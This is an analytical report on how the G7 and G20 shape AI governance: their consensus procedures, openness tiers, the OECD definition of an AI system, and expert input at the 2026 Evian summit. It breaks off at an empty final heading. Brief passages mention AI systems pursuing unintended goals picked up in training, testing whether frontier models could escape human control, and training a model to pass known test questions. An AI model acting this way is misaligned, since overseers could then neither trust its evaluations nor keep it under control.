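# The G7 and G20 in AI governance: shared terms, expertise, best practice and monitoring

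## What the G7 and G20 are and how they reach agreements

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal executive intergovernmental forums, in which heads of government and ministers meet and agree on joint texts. Both began as places to discuss the world economy and have since taken up many other subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI) from 2018. They have no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, and their agreements are not legally binding, so they cannot regulate AI. They might still support AI safety and security, for example by settling shared terms or keeping track of promises, but how much of this work they can do is disputed.

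The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union attends but never chairs, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*. Six of the seven countries held the first summit in 1975, at Rambouillet in France, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over the annexation of Crimea. The group has no formal criteria for membership, but all the members are rich democracies. Together they accounted for about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

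The G20 includes the G7 countries plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Türkiye, along with the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and heads of government have also met in it since the 2008 financial crisis. Its members have roughly 80 percent of world GDP and 60 percent of the world's people, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), which assesses the first full cycle of leaders' summits and draws on a survey of members. The host has considerable influence over who attends. The United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026, has barred South Africa, a step that *The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), describes as a precedent for later hosts.

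### How a text comes about

Work on a G7 or G20 text starts with the presidency, the member government that chairs the forum for a year. The G7 presidency rotates in a fixed order (France, United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada), with France holding it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The G20 presidency rotates among five regional groups of countries. The presidency chooses the year's priorities, decides which ministers will meet, invites guests and supplies the resources. France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for 2026, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2026).

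Each leader has a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates for them all year. Working groups of officials from the relevant ministries sit below the sherpas. The G20 has 21 of these groups, 15 on the sherpas' side and six on the finance ministries'. The presidency writes a draft, and officials go through it line by line and put anything they cannot agree on in square brackets. Ministers adopt a declaration for their own field. The sherpas take the remaining disputes to the summit, where the leaders settle or drop them and endorse the remaining text.

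Leaders also give instructions to ministers. At the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, G7 leaders told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers agreed on one in Toronto that October. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 21 commitments in it. (John Kirton belongs to the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that archives summit texts and scores how far governments act on them.) The plan had called for an overview of initiatives for measuring the energy use of AI models, and G7 digital ministers noted a French one in May 2026, under a different presidency (G7, 2026).

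The G7 and G20 agree on texts by consensus, not by vote, so any one government can keep a line out. If members seem unlikely to agree on a full communiqué, the presidency can split the material into shorter consensus statements or issue a chair's statement in its own name alone. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the G7 has now gone two summits in a row without a joint communiqué. At Evian-les-Bains in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said the leaders had unanimously adopted nine separate statements, according to remarks published by the G7 Research Group.

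Neither forum has a treaty, a secretariat, a budget of its own or any means of enforcement. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs writes that the G7 has no legal existence and no official members. One consequence of this informality is that the G20 lacks a proper archive. About 70 percent of its members told the South African G20 Presidency that past documents were not easy to access, and many rely on the University of Toronto's database. Still, 80 percent of members called the level of informality appropriate, though 35 percent thought the G20 had not been effective at carrying out its earlier commitments.

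Unlike the G7 and G20, treaty organisations such as the United Nations, NATO and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) have charters and standing staff. The OECD does much of the G7's technical work on AI. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring engineers and companies together to write technical specifications, which firms can use to show that they comply with regulation, as Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* explains. In a network of regulators, the participants already hold legal powers at home and coordinate how they use them. The Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and financial supervisors meet, is close to this type. G20 leaders set it up after the 2008 crash, and the G7 launched the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.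 So the forums have more than once created another body when a job needed permanent staff.

### AI at the summits, 2018 to 2026

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018. Kirton counts 24, of which 21 dealt with risks. In 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI Principles drawn from the OECD's. At Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders told ministers to start what became the Hiroshima Process, which within six months produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The 2025 Kananaskis summit produced a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with 47 commitments, only eight of which recognised any risk, by Kirton's count. At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders used their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) to ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks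 of AI. They also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share information about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In September 2026, G20 ministers agreed a statement at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six pillars, which run from pro-innovation policy to supply chains and do not include safety or security.

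G7 leaders have made AI commitments unevenly across summits, with two in the four years between Charlevoix and Hiroshima. When the number rose again, the focus had shifted from AI's risks to its rewards, a change at Kananaskis that Kirton calls deliberate.

### The case for using the forums, and the doubts

The case for giving the G7 and G20 a part in AI safety is that their members are home to most developers of frontier models and most of the computing power behind them, their leaders can commit whole governments, and an informal consensus takes less time than a treaty. These features would make the forums suitable for supporting work that needs no legal force.

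Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, makes the most enthusiastic case for cooperation, arguing that national AI rules can work only with a common or coordinated G7 approach, partly because technology companies would otherwise face eight separate sets of rules. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, makes a milder case for the G20, because it reaches across five continents. Brookings argued more generally for cooperation among like-minded governments, because divergent rules raise compliance costs, especially for small firms.

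The premise about developers and computing power is true of the G7 mainly because of the United States. Its agreement therefore matters much more than that of the other six members on the safety of frontier models. Heads of AI companies from every G7 country attended a working session at Evian, but *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes governments preoccupied with their dependence on the United States. On 12 June, days before the summit, the US government had ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide without notice. The leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

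China, the main rival to the American developers, is outside the G7, and Bitter doubts that an arrangement without it can claim universal legitimacy. China belongs to the G20, so the premise is stronger for that forum, but agreement there is likely to be harder.

A head of government can instruct the finance, security and digital ministries at once, which no regulator or standards committee can do. Kirton adds that G7 governments follow through, with average compliance of 92 percent on AI commitments against 78 percent on all subjects. The 92 percent figure is weak evidence because it rests on four commitments, one from each of four summits. Six months later, Kirton put compliance with the AI and quantum computing commitments of 2018 and 2025 at 74 percent.

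There is also a counterexample from Charlevoix, the summit where the G7's AI work began. Donald Trump withdrew American support for the communiqué just after agreeing to it, amid a quarrel with the Canadian hosts over trade (Fortune, 2018). Even a president who means to keep a promise cannot bind a legislature, a successor or the private companies that build most frontier models.

There is better evidence that non-binding agreements are faster to reach. Radu, who sorted 28 AI governance initiatives by how binding they are, observes that non-binding ones take less time to negotiate. The Hiroshima code took under six months, while the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI took years. But governments reach consensus quickly only when they nearly agree to begin with. At the 2019 Osaka summit, which welcomed the AI Principles, the sherpas worked for two days without a break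 and at 2 a.m. on the last night still had no text that every leader could accept, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Multilateralism Is Dead. Long Live the G-7*. Even on innovation, a subject most governments like, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" after Chapel Hill.

AI oversight is a harder subject. On the day the ministers met, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US would press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. A presidency that takes this position can reach consensus quickly, but the agreement will probably include little about safety.

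Some critics doubt the G7 as a whole. CFR cites Laura von Daniels of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who warned after the 2023 summit that the G7's priorities could fail without support from countries outside it, and Thomas Liu of the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy in Toronto, who wrote in 2025 that the group was fast becoming "a ritualized gathering". Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry want to rescue the G7 with proposals that would make it rather less informal. Kirton (2026) writes in a preview of the Evian summit that these include new members, a permanent secretariat and a troika, in which past, present and future presidencies work together.

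G20 members disagree about whether a forum whose agreements have no legal force is good at jobs that don't need it. Several told the South African G20 Presidency that they wanted stronger monitoring, so that commitments would outlast the presidency that drafted them. Others warned against more monitoring, arguing that governments reach consensus precisely because the commitments aren't binding. Both could be right, because governments readily sign promises they can break without consequence, but a signature on its own is then weak evidence that they will act. Radu gives an example from outside the G7 and G20. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by mid-2024 fewer than a quarter had put its policy tools into practice.

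### Five supporting jobs

The argument is easier to judge one job at a time, because the five jobs ask for different things.

- Settling shared terms means getting governments to use the same word for the same system, risk or event, as many now do with the OECD's definition of an AI system. It has worked if the term turns up in a law, a technical standard or a company's reporting, and not just in the next communiqué.
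- Bringing experts together means putting people who build, test or study AI in front of the officials who draft the texts. The test is whether a text or a policy changes because of what they said.
- Identifying disagreements means finding out where governments differ on AI, and why, and putting it on record. An outsider should be able to tell from that record which government objects to what.
- Spreading best practice means collecting methods that have worked in one place and getting others to take them up; the Hiroshima code of conduct is the G7's main attempt. What counts is adoption by organisations that did not already work that way.
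- Monitoring is the regular collection of information on whether someone is keeping a commitment. (Verification is stricter: it means checking that information against evidence which the monitored party does not control.) A monitoring scheme passes if it would expose a government or company that had broken its word.

Declarations and guidance documents are quick to produce, and much of the work on shared terms and best practice takes that form. Radu places expert bodies, action plans and monitoring tools in a middle category between these documents and binding law. The classification suggests that the G7 and G20 will have more trouble with this category, because they have no staff of their own. Its instruments don't need legal force, but they often need a secretariat or at least one paid employee, and monitoring tools also need long-term funding.

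## Agreeing on shared terms for AI

Governments can agree to use the same term, to define it the same way, or to measure what it describes the same way. In summit texts, they mostly agree on terms and occasionally on definitions. But regulators need a common measurement to compare companies or countries, and a shared definition doesn't guarantee one.

Firms and supervisors can share a definition and still count AI models differently. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that some firms classify a model they bought and then modified as "third-party", while others classify it as "internally developed". Suppose a bank built four of its ten AI models, licensed three that it uses unchanged, and licensed three more that it retrained on its own data. If its supervisor asks what share are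 third-party, defined as obtained from an outside provider, the bank could answer 60 percent by counting the retrained models or 30 percent by leaving them out. The lower figure omits half of the bank's exposure, which matters if a flaw turns up in a popular model and the supervisor needs to know how many banks depend on it.

### The G7's vocabulary for open models

People mostly agree that "open source" in ordinary software means anyone may use, study, change and share the code. An AI model has more parts. Its developer collects training data, writes code to train and run the model, and ends up with weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. A developer can publish some of these and keep the rest private. Companies publish the weights of most models they advertise as open, but not the training data.

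Many definitions of openness existed before the G7 took up the subject. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites a review that found 98 distinct concepts of openness. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades models on 17 components. But few had adopted the OSI's definition two years after it was proposed, according to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a commentary by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk.

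On 29 May 2026, digital ministers meeting in Paris approved another attempt at shared terms, the *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (G7, 2026). They wanted to reduce uncertainty for buyers and discourage "open washing", in which a company uses the word "open" to suggest it has released more than it has. The G7 has no staff of its own and had help from organisations that had already spent years on the problem. Staff from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) spent three months helping to draft the text and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris (Open Source Initiative, 2026). The OECD was also involved (G7 France, *Le G7 s'engage pour un numérique responsable*, 2026).

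The ministers set out four tiers of openness, all of which require the developer to release the model free of charge.

| Tier | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | Required in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | Required, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then describe the missing data in detail | Open source |
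| Open Weights AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by commercial purpose, country or type of use |

Deployment code is the code that someone needs to run the model. An open source licence, in the ministers' glossary, lets anyone use, inspect, modify and redistribute the material without restrictions. The glossary also sets out how a developer should describe its training data: where all of it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, with a list of the sets that others can download or buy. (In the University of Toronto's copy, the description "must should include" these details. A negotiator would care a good deal about which of the two verbs was meant to stay.)

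The G7 set a stricter requirement for training data than the OSI had. The OSI's definition requires a detailed description of the data but not the data themselves. The G7 accepts a description only if the developer cannot share the data, so a company that keeps its data secret for commercial reasons could meet the OSI's definition but not the G7's definition of "Open Source AI".

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and calls the model "open weight". In the G7's terms, however, it is Weights Available AI, the least open tier, because its licence restricts commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause that covers businesses offering the model as a service. Once such a business and its affiliates take more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any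 commercial use.

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max fall into different tiers, going by the licence terms in RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). The 27-billion-parameter version has a standard Apache licence, which makes it Open Weights AI, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has commercial restrictions and is only Weights Available AI. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is a rare candidate for Open Source AI with Open Data, because its developers publish the data and code along with the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss has Apache-licensed weights, so it counts as Open Weights AI, although *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists it as "partially open" on its own scale of openness.

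### Criticism and uptake

RedMonk made the sharpest criticism within days of the ministers' meeting. Its analysts classified the 40 models in their sample that were not closed, half as Open Weights AI and half as Weights Available AI. None reached either of the two tiers with "open source" in the name, though the analysts had left out OLMo and a similar model, Pythia, which they considered uncompetitive. They questioned whether a definition matters if no leading model can meet it, and concluded that the G7 had in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights". They rather liked this result because "open source" could keep its old meaning for code, but they doubted that the G7 could get companies to use its terms and wondered whether governments should be defining them.

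The OSI's part in the drafting partly answers the question about governments, but it doesn't mean users will care. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit community that runs open models, found purists who disagreed about how to apply "open source" to AI, some of whom demanded the training code and data as well as the weights. It also found pragmatists, who cared about what a model let them do rather than whether its licence met a definition.

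A more basic problem for AI safety is that Open Weights AI and Weights Available AI differ in what users are legally allowed to do, whereas the danger of misuse depends on what they are able to do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a malicious user who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot take the weights back. A licence is unlikely to stop such a person. Kimi K3 is in the least open tier, but anyone with enough hardware can tamper with it just as they could with OLMo, and it is a much more capable model. A policymaker who read the tiers as a scale of risk would wrongly rank Kimi K3 as less risky than OLMo.

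The G7 ministers mentioned dual-use concerns (the same capability can serve harmful as well as useful ends) and security vulnerabilities, but left the risks to "future work". They could have started earlier, because the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), published nine months before, already covered the risks of releasing model weights and how to weigh the marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already do without it. In their declaration, the ministers cited a different OECD paper, on the benefits of openness.

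The text is a non-binding reference that doesn't change national law, and the ministers concede in it that the meaning of open-weight and open source AI "remains contested". The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk from some documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training code or data. A model that counts only as Open Weights AI in the G7's vocabulary can therefore qualify as open source under the law that applies in three G7 countries.

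There has been little sign since May that anyone has adopted the four terms. In *From G7's Vision on AI Openness to EU's Tech Sovereignty Package*, the OSI's executive director, Duane O'Brien (2026), says the OSI pressed for open source principles in both texts, but doesn't suggest that the EU package uses the G7's tiers. In August, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted a model as open-weight if people could download its parameters, whatever the licence. In September RedMonk, which had examined the G7's tiers closely, described the larger Qwen model as "source available". In November Tse and colleagues wrote that there was "no single agreed definition of AI openness" and named the OSI's and the Linux Foundation's approaches as recognised ones, but didn't include the G7's.

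The new labels have had only six months to catch on, but the companies that would have to use them are mostly outside the G7's reach, because nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 come from China. Developers can be careful with a term when their users care about it. Moonshot, for example, avoids calling Kimi K3 "open source", and Willison gives it credit for this. Users do not yet care as much about the G7's distinction between open and available weights.

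### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system has spread much more widely. In 2019 the OECD defined it as a machine-based system that, for a set of human-defined objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. By 2023 this definition had begun to look dated. Chatbots and image generators produce text and pictures, which don't fit easily under predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system that learns from data may also pursue an objective that no human has written down.

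The OECD's member governments revised their definition of an AI system in November 2023. They added "content" to the list of outputs and replaced "human-defined objectives" with objectives that may be explicit or implicit. They also wrote that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. The change to objectives matters for safety because a system that has picked up an unintended goal in training now clearly falls within the definition.

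EU legislators, then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, adopted the new wording almost unchanged. So did the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The definition appeared in the G7's openness glossary in May 2026. The glossary follows the AI Act's clause order rather than the OECD's, so the United States and Japan have endorsed a sentence that is law in the EU, although the glossary itself is not binding.

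The G7 and the G20 appear to have added little to the shared terms for AI. The OECD drafted them, legislators and treaty negotiators gave them legal force, and the G7 repeated them two and a half years after they were revised. The G20 widened the audience for the OECD's principles. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 47 governments that adhere to the principles. China and India are not among them, but both welcomed the G20's version at Osaka. However, the annex that G20 members agreed reproduced the principles and policy recommendations without the definitions, so China endorsed the principles without endorsing the OECD's definition of an AI system.

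This endorsement may have made the OECD's work the natural starting point for everyone else, but the EU had its own reason to borrow the definition. Companies that sell on both sides of the Atlantic would rather not work with two definitions, and the AI Act's preamble mentions the aim of staying close to the work of international organisations.

Governments can adopt the same definition of AI and still disagree about which systems it covers. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on applying the AI Act's definition exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction systems. Another government could adopt the same wording but interpret "infers" more broadly, and so count thousands of systems that the Commission excludes.

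### What missing definitions cost financial supervisors

Financial authorities do not share a single definition of AI. South Africa, as G20 president in 2025, asked the Financial Stability Board how authorities could monitor the use of AI in finance and related weaknesses. The Board surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority were collecting data on AI adoption, but the Board found that their definitions of AI varied widely. Some used the OECD's definition or the AI Act's, others had written their own, and a few had none.

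Respondents said their main difficulties included the lack of agreed definitions, the cost of monitoring, and judging how critical an AI service is to a bank. Without common definitions and metrics, firms report inconsistently, and supervisors struggle to compare results across countries and years. The data are also sparse, because fewer than half of the respondents collect them every year and none do so more often. Better definitions wouldn't make collection more frequent, but they would make the existing surveys more useful.

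Several respondents wanted international bodies to develop more comparable taxonomies. The Board concluded only that it and the standard-setting bodies "could" work towards closer alignment where this was relevant and feasible. The glossary in its report provides a small example of the problem. It defines open-weight models as those whose developers disclose the learned parameters, with no condition about the licence. All seven G7 governments have authorities on the Board, yet Kimi K3 meets the Board's definition but not the one that G7 ministers adopted seven months later.

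The G20 handled this episode rather well. Its presidency put a specific question to a body with permanent staff and received an answer within its one-year term, although that answer was a diagnosis of the problem and not a shared definition.

### Vocabulary standards

Defining terms is a core part of standards bodies' work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, which published a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. The committee had started work in 2018, so the vocabulary took about four years, compared with three months for the G7's tiers. It also became outdated quickly. ChatGPT appeared a few months after publication, and the committee had to begin an amendment on generative AI. The 2022 text still defines an AI system by its "human-defined objectives", the phrase that the OECD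 dropped the following year.

Users had to wait for the standard, but its definitions are precise. It covers more than a hundred terms and distinguishes between words that summit drafters tend to use interchangeably, such as reliability, robustness and resilience. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. That definition is debatable, since it leaves open whose expectations count, but anyone who uses it must at least say how they would check for trustworthiness.

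An ISO/IEC definition is voluntary too, but it has routes into law and commerce that a ministers' text lacks. A company can write it into a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard auditors use to certify how companies handle AI, relies on the vocabulary for its terms. World Trade Organization rules also direct governments to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows standards the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, although following a vocabulary alone would not be enough.

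The G7 is therefore most useful while a term is new and the standards committees haven't finished defining it. Its openness tiers would last longer if a standards body adopted them, as legislators adopted the OECD's definition. The ministers called for continued work with open source communities on shared standards, but didn't name a body to do it or set a date.

### Agreement by vagueness

This suggests that leaders can agree on the most common words in summit texts because nobody has said what those words mean. The adjectives the G7 uses most often for AI are a fair way to test this explanation.

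In October 2023, as the Hiroshima Process got under way, G7 leaders (2023) wrote of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". According to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, they adopted a further statement that December on their common vision of trustworthy AI and recognised that its specifics might vary among members. In effect, the governments agreed to use the word "trustworthy" but let each member decide for itself what it meant.

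By the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the G7 had changed the adjectives it used for AI. G7 leaders (2025) wanted "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and G7 ministers (2025) repeated the phrase in their declaration that year. G7 digital ministers used it again in Paris in May 2026, and used "safe" and "safety" only about children online. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name that June.

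Dropping "safe" counts against the cynical explanation, at least in its simple form, because governments would have little reason to remove a word that meant nothing. The word had come to stand for a policy that gave considerable weight to the risks of advanced AI, and its removal fits the shift from risks to rewards that Kirton found in the Kananaskis commitments. Readers can therefore learn something about the governments' priorities from the choice of adjective, even though no one could use it to test an AI system.

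The ministers in Paris still addressed safety, though they no longer used the word. Under the heading "Promoting Secure AI", they listed design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Many researchers would class most of these as safety issues, but they would also expect some mention of people losing control of an advanced system. A government that wanted to leave this risk out could do so more easily under the term "secure" than under "safe".

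A vague term matters more when leaders attach an instruction to it. G7 leaders did not define "frontier artificial intelligence models" when they gave finance ministers and cyber experts their tasks at Evian. The omission hardly matters for a discussion among officials, but legislators have to set a threshold, and they have set different ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. A model between the two thresholds can face the EU's strictest duties and fall outside California's law.

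The Evian leaders, quoted by Bitter, agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. With such standards, two governments testing the same model could expect comparable results, which shared descriptive terms alone cannot ensure. But the leaders agreed only that there should be common methods, and designing a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires specialists. The Paris ministers had already planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks comparable, with participants including the OECD and an international network of government testing bodies.

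## Bringing experts together

No G7 leader can personally judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The day before the leaders met the heads of AI companies at Evian, Kirton wrote that none of the leaders was an expert on AI, and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked them all by showing how vulnerable their countries' computer systems were. The leaders have to rely on people who know more, so it matters who those people work for and how long they stay.

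### Four kinds of expert input

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and governments want to know whether it could help an amateur hack into a bank. A scientific panel would review the published studies on AI and hacking and report how strong the evidence is. A testing team would have the model attack a copy of a bank's network and see how far it got. An adviser to the negotiators might warn them that the word "cyberattack" in their draft also covers the mock attacks that banks commission to find their own weaknesses. The developer would explain why its safeguards are good enough.

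The four activities that officials tend to call expert input need different conditions. A scientific assessment needs to be independent of both governments and companies, because either may dislike the findings. It also needs to be repeated, probably every year in a field that moves this fast, so that readers can see what has changed. A small secretariat is enough for that.

Testers of AI models need permanent staff, a lot of computing power, and secret test questions, since a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. They depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, yet they must be free to report a bad result. Governments disagree about how much independence to require. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), the EU wants several independent checks and won't rely on companies' own assessments alone, while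 the United States relies mainly on internal or industry-driven standards.

An adviser to negotiators can have a stake in the outcome, as long as everyone knows what it is. The Open Source Initiative promotes open source, for example, but it was still a useful adviser on the G7's tiers of openness. Advisers need to stay for the whole negotiation, and it helps the next presidency if some stay on afterwards. Nobody expects companies to be independent when they put their own case, so the safeguard is to let their rivals and critics speak too.

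### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018, early in the G7's work on AI, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI at a G7 conference in Montreal. They modelled this scientific body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors review climate research for governments. The United States was the only G7 member that declined to support the panel, because the Trump administration feared it would lead to regulation that hampered American companies. The administration changed its position in May 2020, and the following month 14 countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

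By then the plan had shrunk. GPAI's experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation, and mostly produced reports and small practical projects. They did not write a regular assessment of the science for ministers to respond to. The G7 supplied no staff. The OECD hosted a secretariat, and Canada and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris to support the experts.

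GPAI grew to 29 members, but the OECD had meanwhile built its own network of AI experts and a working party of officials. Many governments belonged to both organisations, which did similar work, and one of them relied heavily on money from a couple of its members. The two merged in July 2024. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries, and its experts gained support from a permanent staff. The experts probably lost some independence, since the OECD answers to its member governments.

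Canada and France first imagined the Global Partnership on AI as an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its work now includes helping to run the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for companies. In May 2026, G7 digital ministers credited the OECD with supporting the framework "through the Global Partnership on AI".

### The Cyber Expert Group

At Evian, G7 leaders asked cyber experts to share best practices and information about frontier models, but qualified the request with the words "as appropriate". The experts already had a group, the Cyber Expert Group.

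The G7 Cyber Expert Group advises finance ministers and central bank governors on the cybersecurity of the financial system (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). Its members come from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. Its subjects include ransomware and the G7's response to a cyber incident in the finance sector, according to the British government page *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). In its September 2025 statement on AI, the group encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early.

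These are the right people to warn banks about a model that is good at finding flaws in banking software, but not to decide whether the model is safe to release or whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The leaders set no deadline and didn't ask for a public report, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the group has done any work on its new task.

National cybersecurity agencies meet in a different G7 body, the Cybersecurity Working Group. The group held a plenary on 27 May 2026, according to the French agency ANSSI (2026), and had by then published guidance on listing the components of AI software (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Digital officials have a third group and foreign ministries a fourth. A model that can break into computers concerns all of them, but for most of 2026 no one was responsible for connecting their work.

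The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is a useful comparison. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reports that on 22 June, five days after Evian, officials from the alliance published a three-page warning that frontier models would transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence and were likely to exceed the industry's expectations. Three of the five governments belong to the G7. The alliance's agencies have worked together for decades and could agree on a technical warning without instruction from a summit.

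### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June, the last day of the summit, the leaders had lunch with the heads of the best-known AI companies. Kirton writes that this was only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company heads at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) also names executives from Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Synthesia (Britain), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India). That makes 11, which matches the number in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The head of Italy's Domyn isn't on the list, though Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks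 on American dominance*, expected the company to attend. Donald Trump brought the US secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury.

The session was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported what the three most prominent guests told the leaders. Altman asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged democracies not to splinter. According to a source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, he also asked for structured access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and cooperation against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

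At the lunch, the companies were making their own case, even when they argued for independent expertise. Large developers can meet testing standards that would strain a small one, and they would expect to help write them. Keeping chips from China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests don't make the proposals bad, and Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." But accounts of the lunch mention no independent scientist or government tester who could have told the leaders which claims were well founded.

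The most pointed objection came from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who told Politico that American companies could make themselves unassailable abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. The following month, in *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, Brookings advised the leaders to accept the executives' proposal, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

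### "Impartial evaluations"

The leaders at Evian backed common standards for assessing AI models in their call on a safer digital space for minors. Bitter quotes the passage accurately, including its mention of "impartial evaluations", but omits the purpose of those evaluations, which is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Without that purpose, the passage may sound like support for the testing that Altman wanted.

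In that text, G7 leaders wrote that science and policymaking benefit from impartial evaluations and common methods, and promised to work with others to support such research. They were referring to chatbots and recommendation systems that children use. They did not agree on common standards for testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control, and the other Evian texts on AI contain no such standards.

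The G7 has moved further on children's online safety than on frontier models. The leaders told ministers to meet regularly on the subject and assess progress by the end of 2026. In October, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion. G7 governments can more easily be impartial on this subject because they are all already under pressure from parents, and none has a frontier laboratory whose future depends on the outcome.

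### From Evian to Paris

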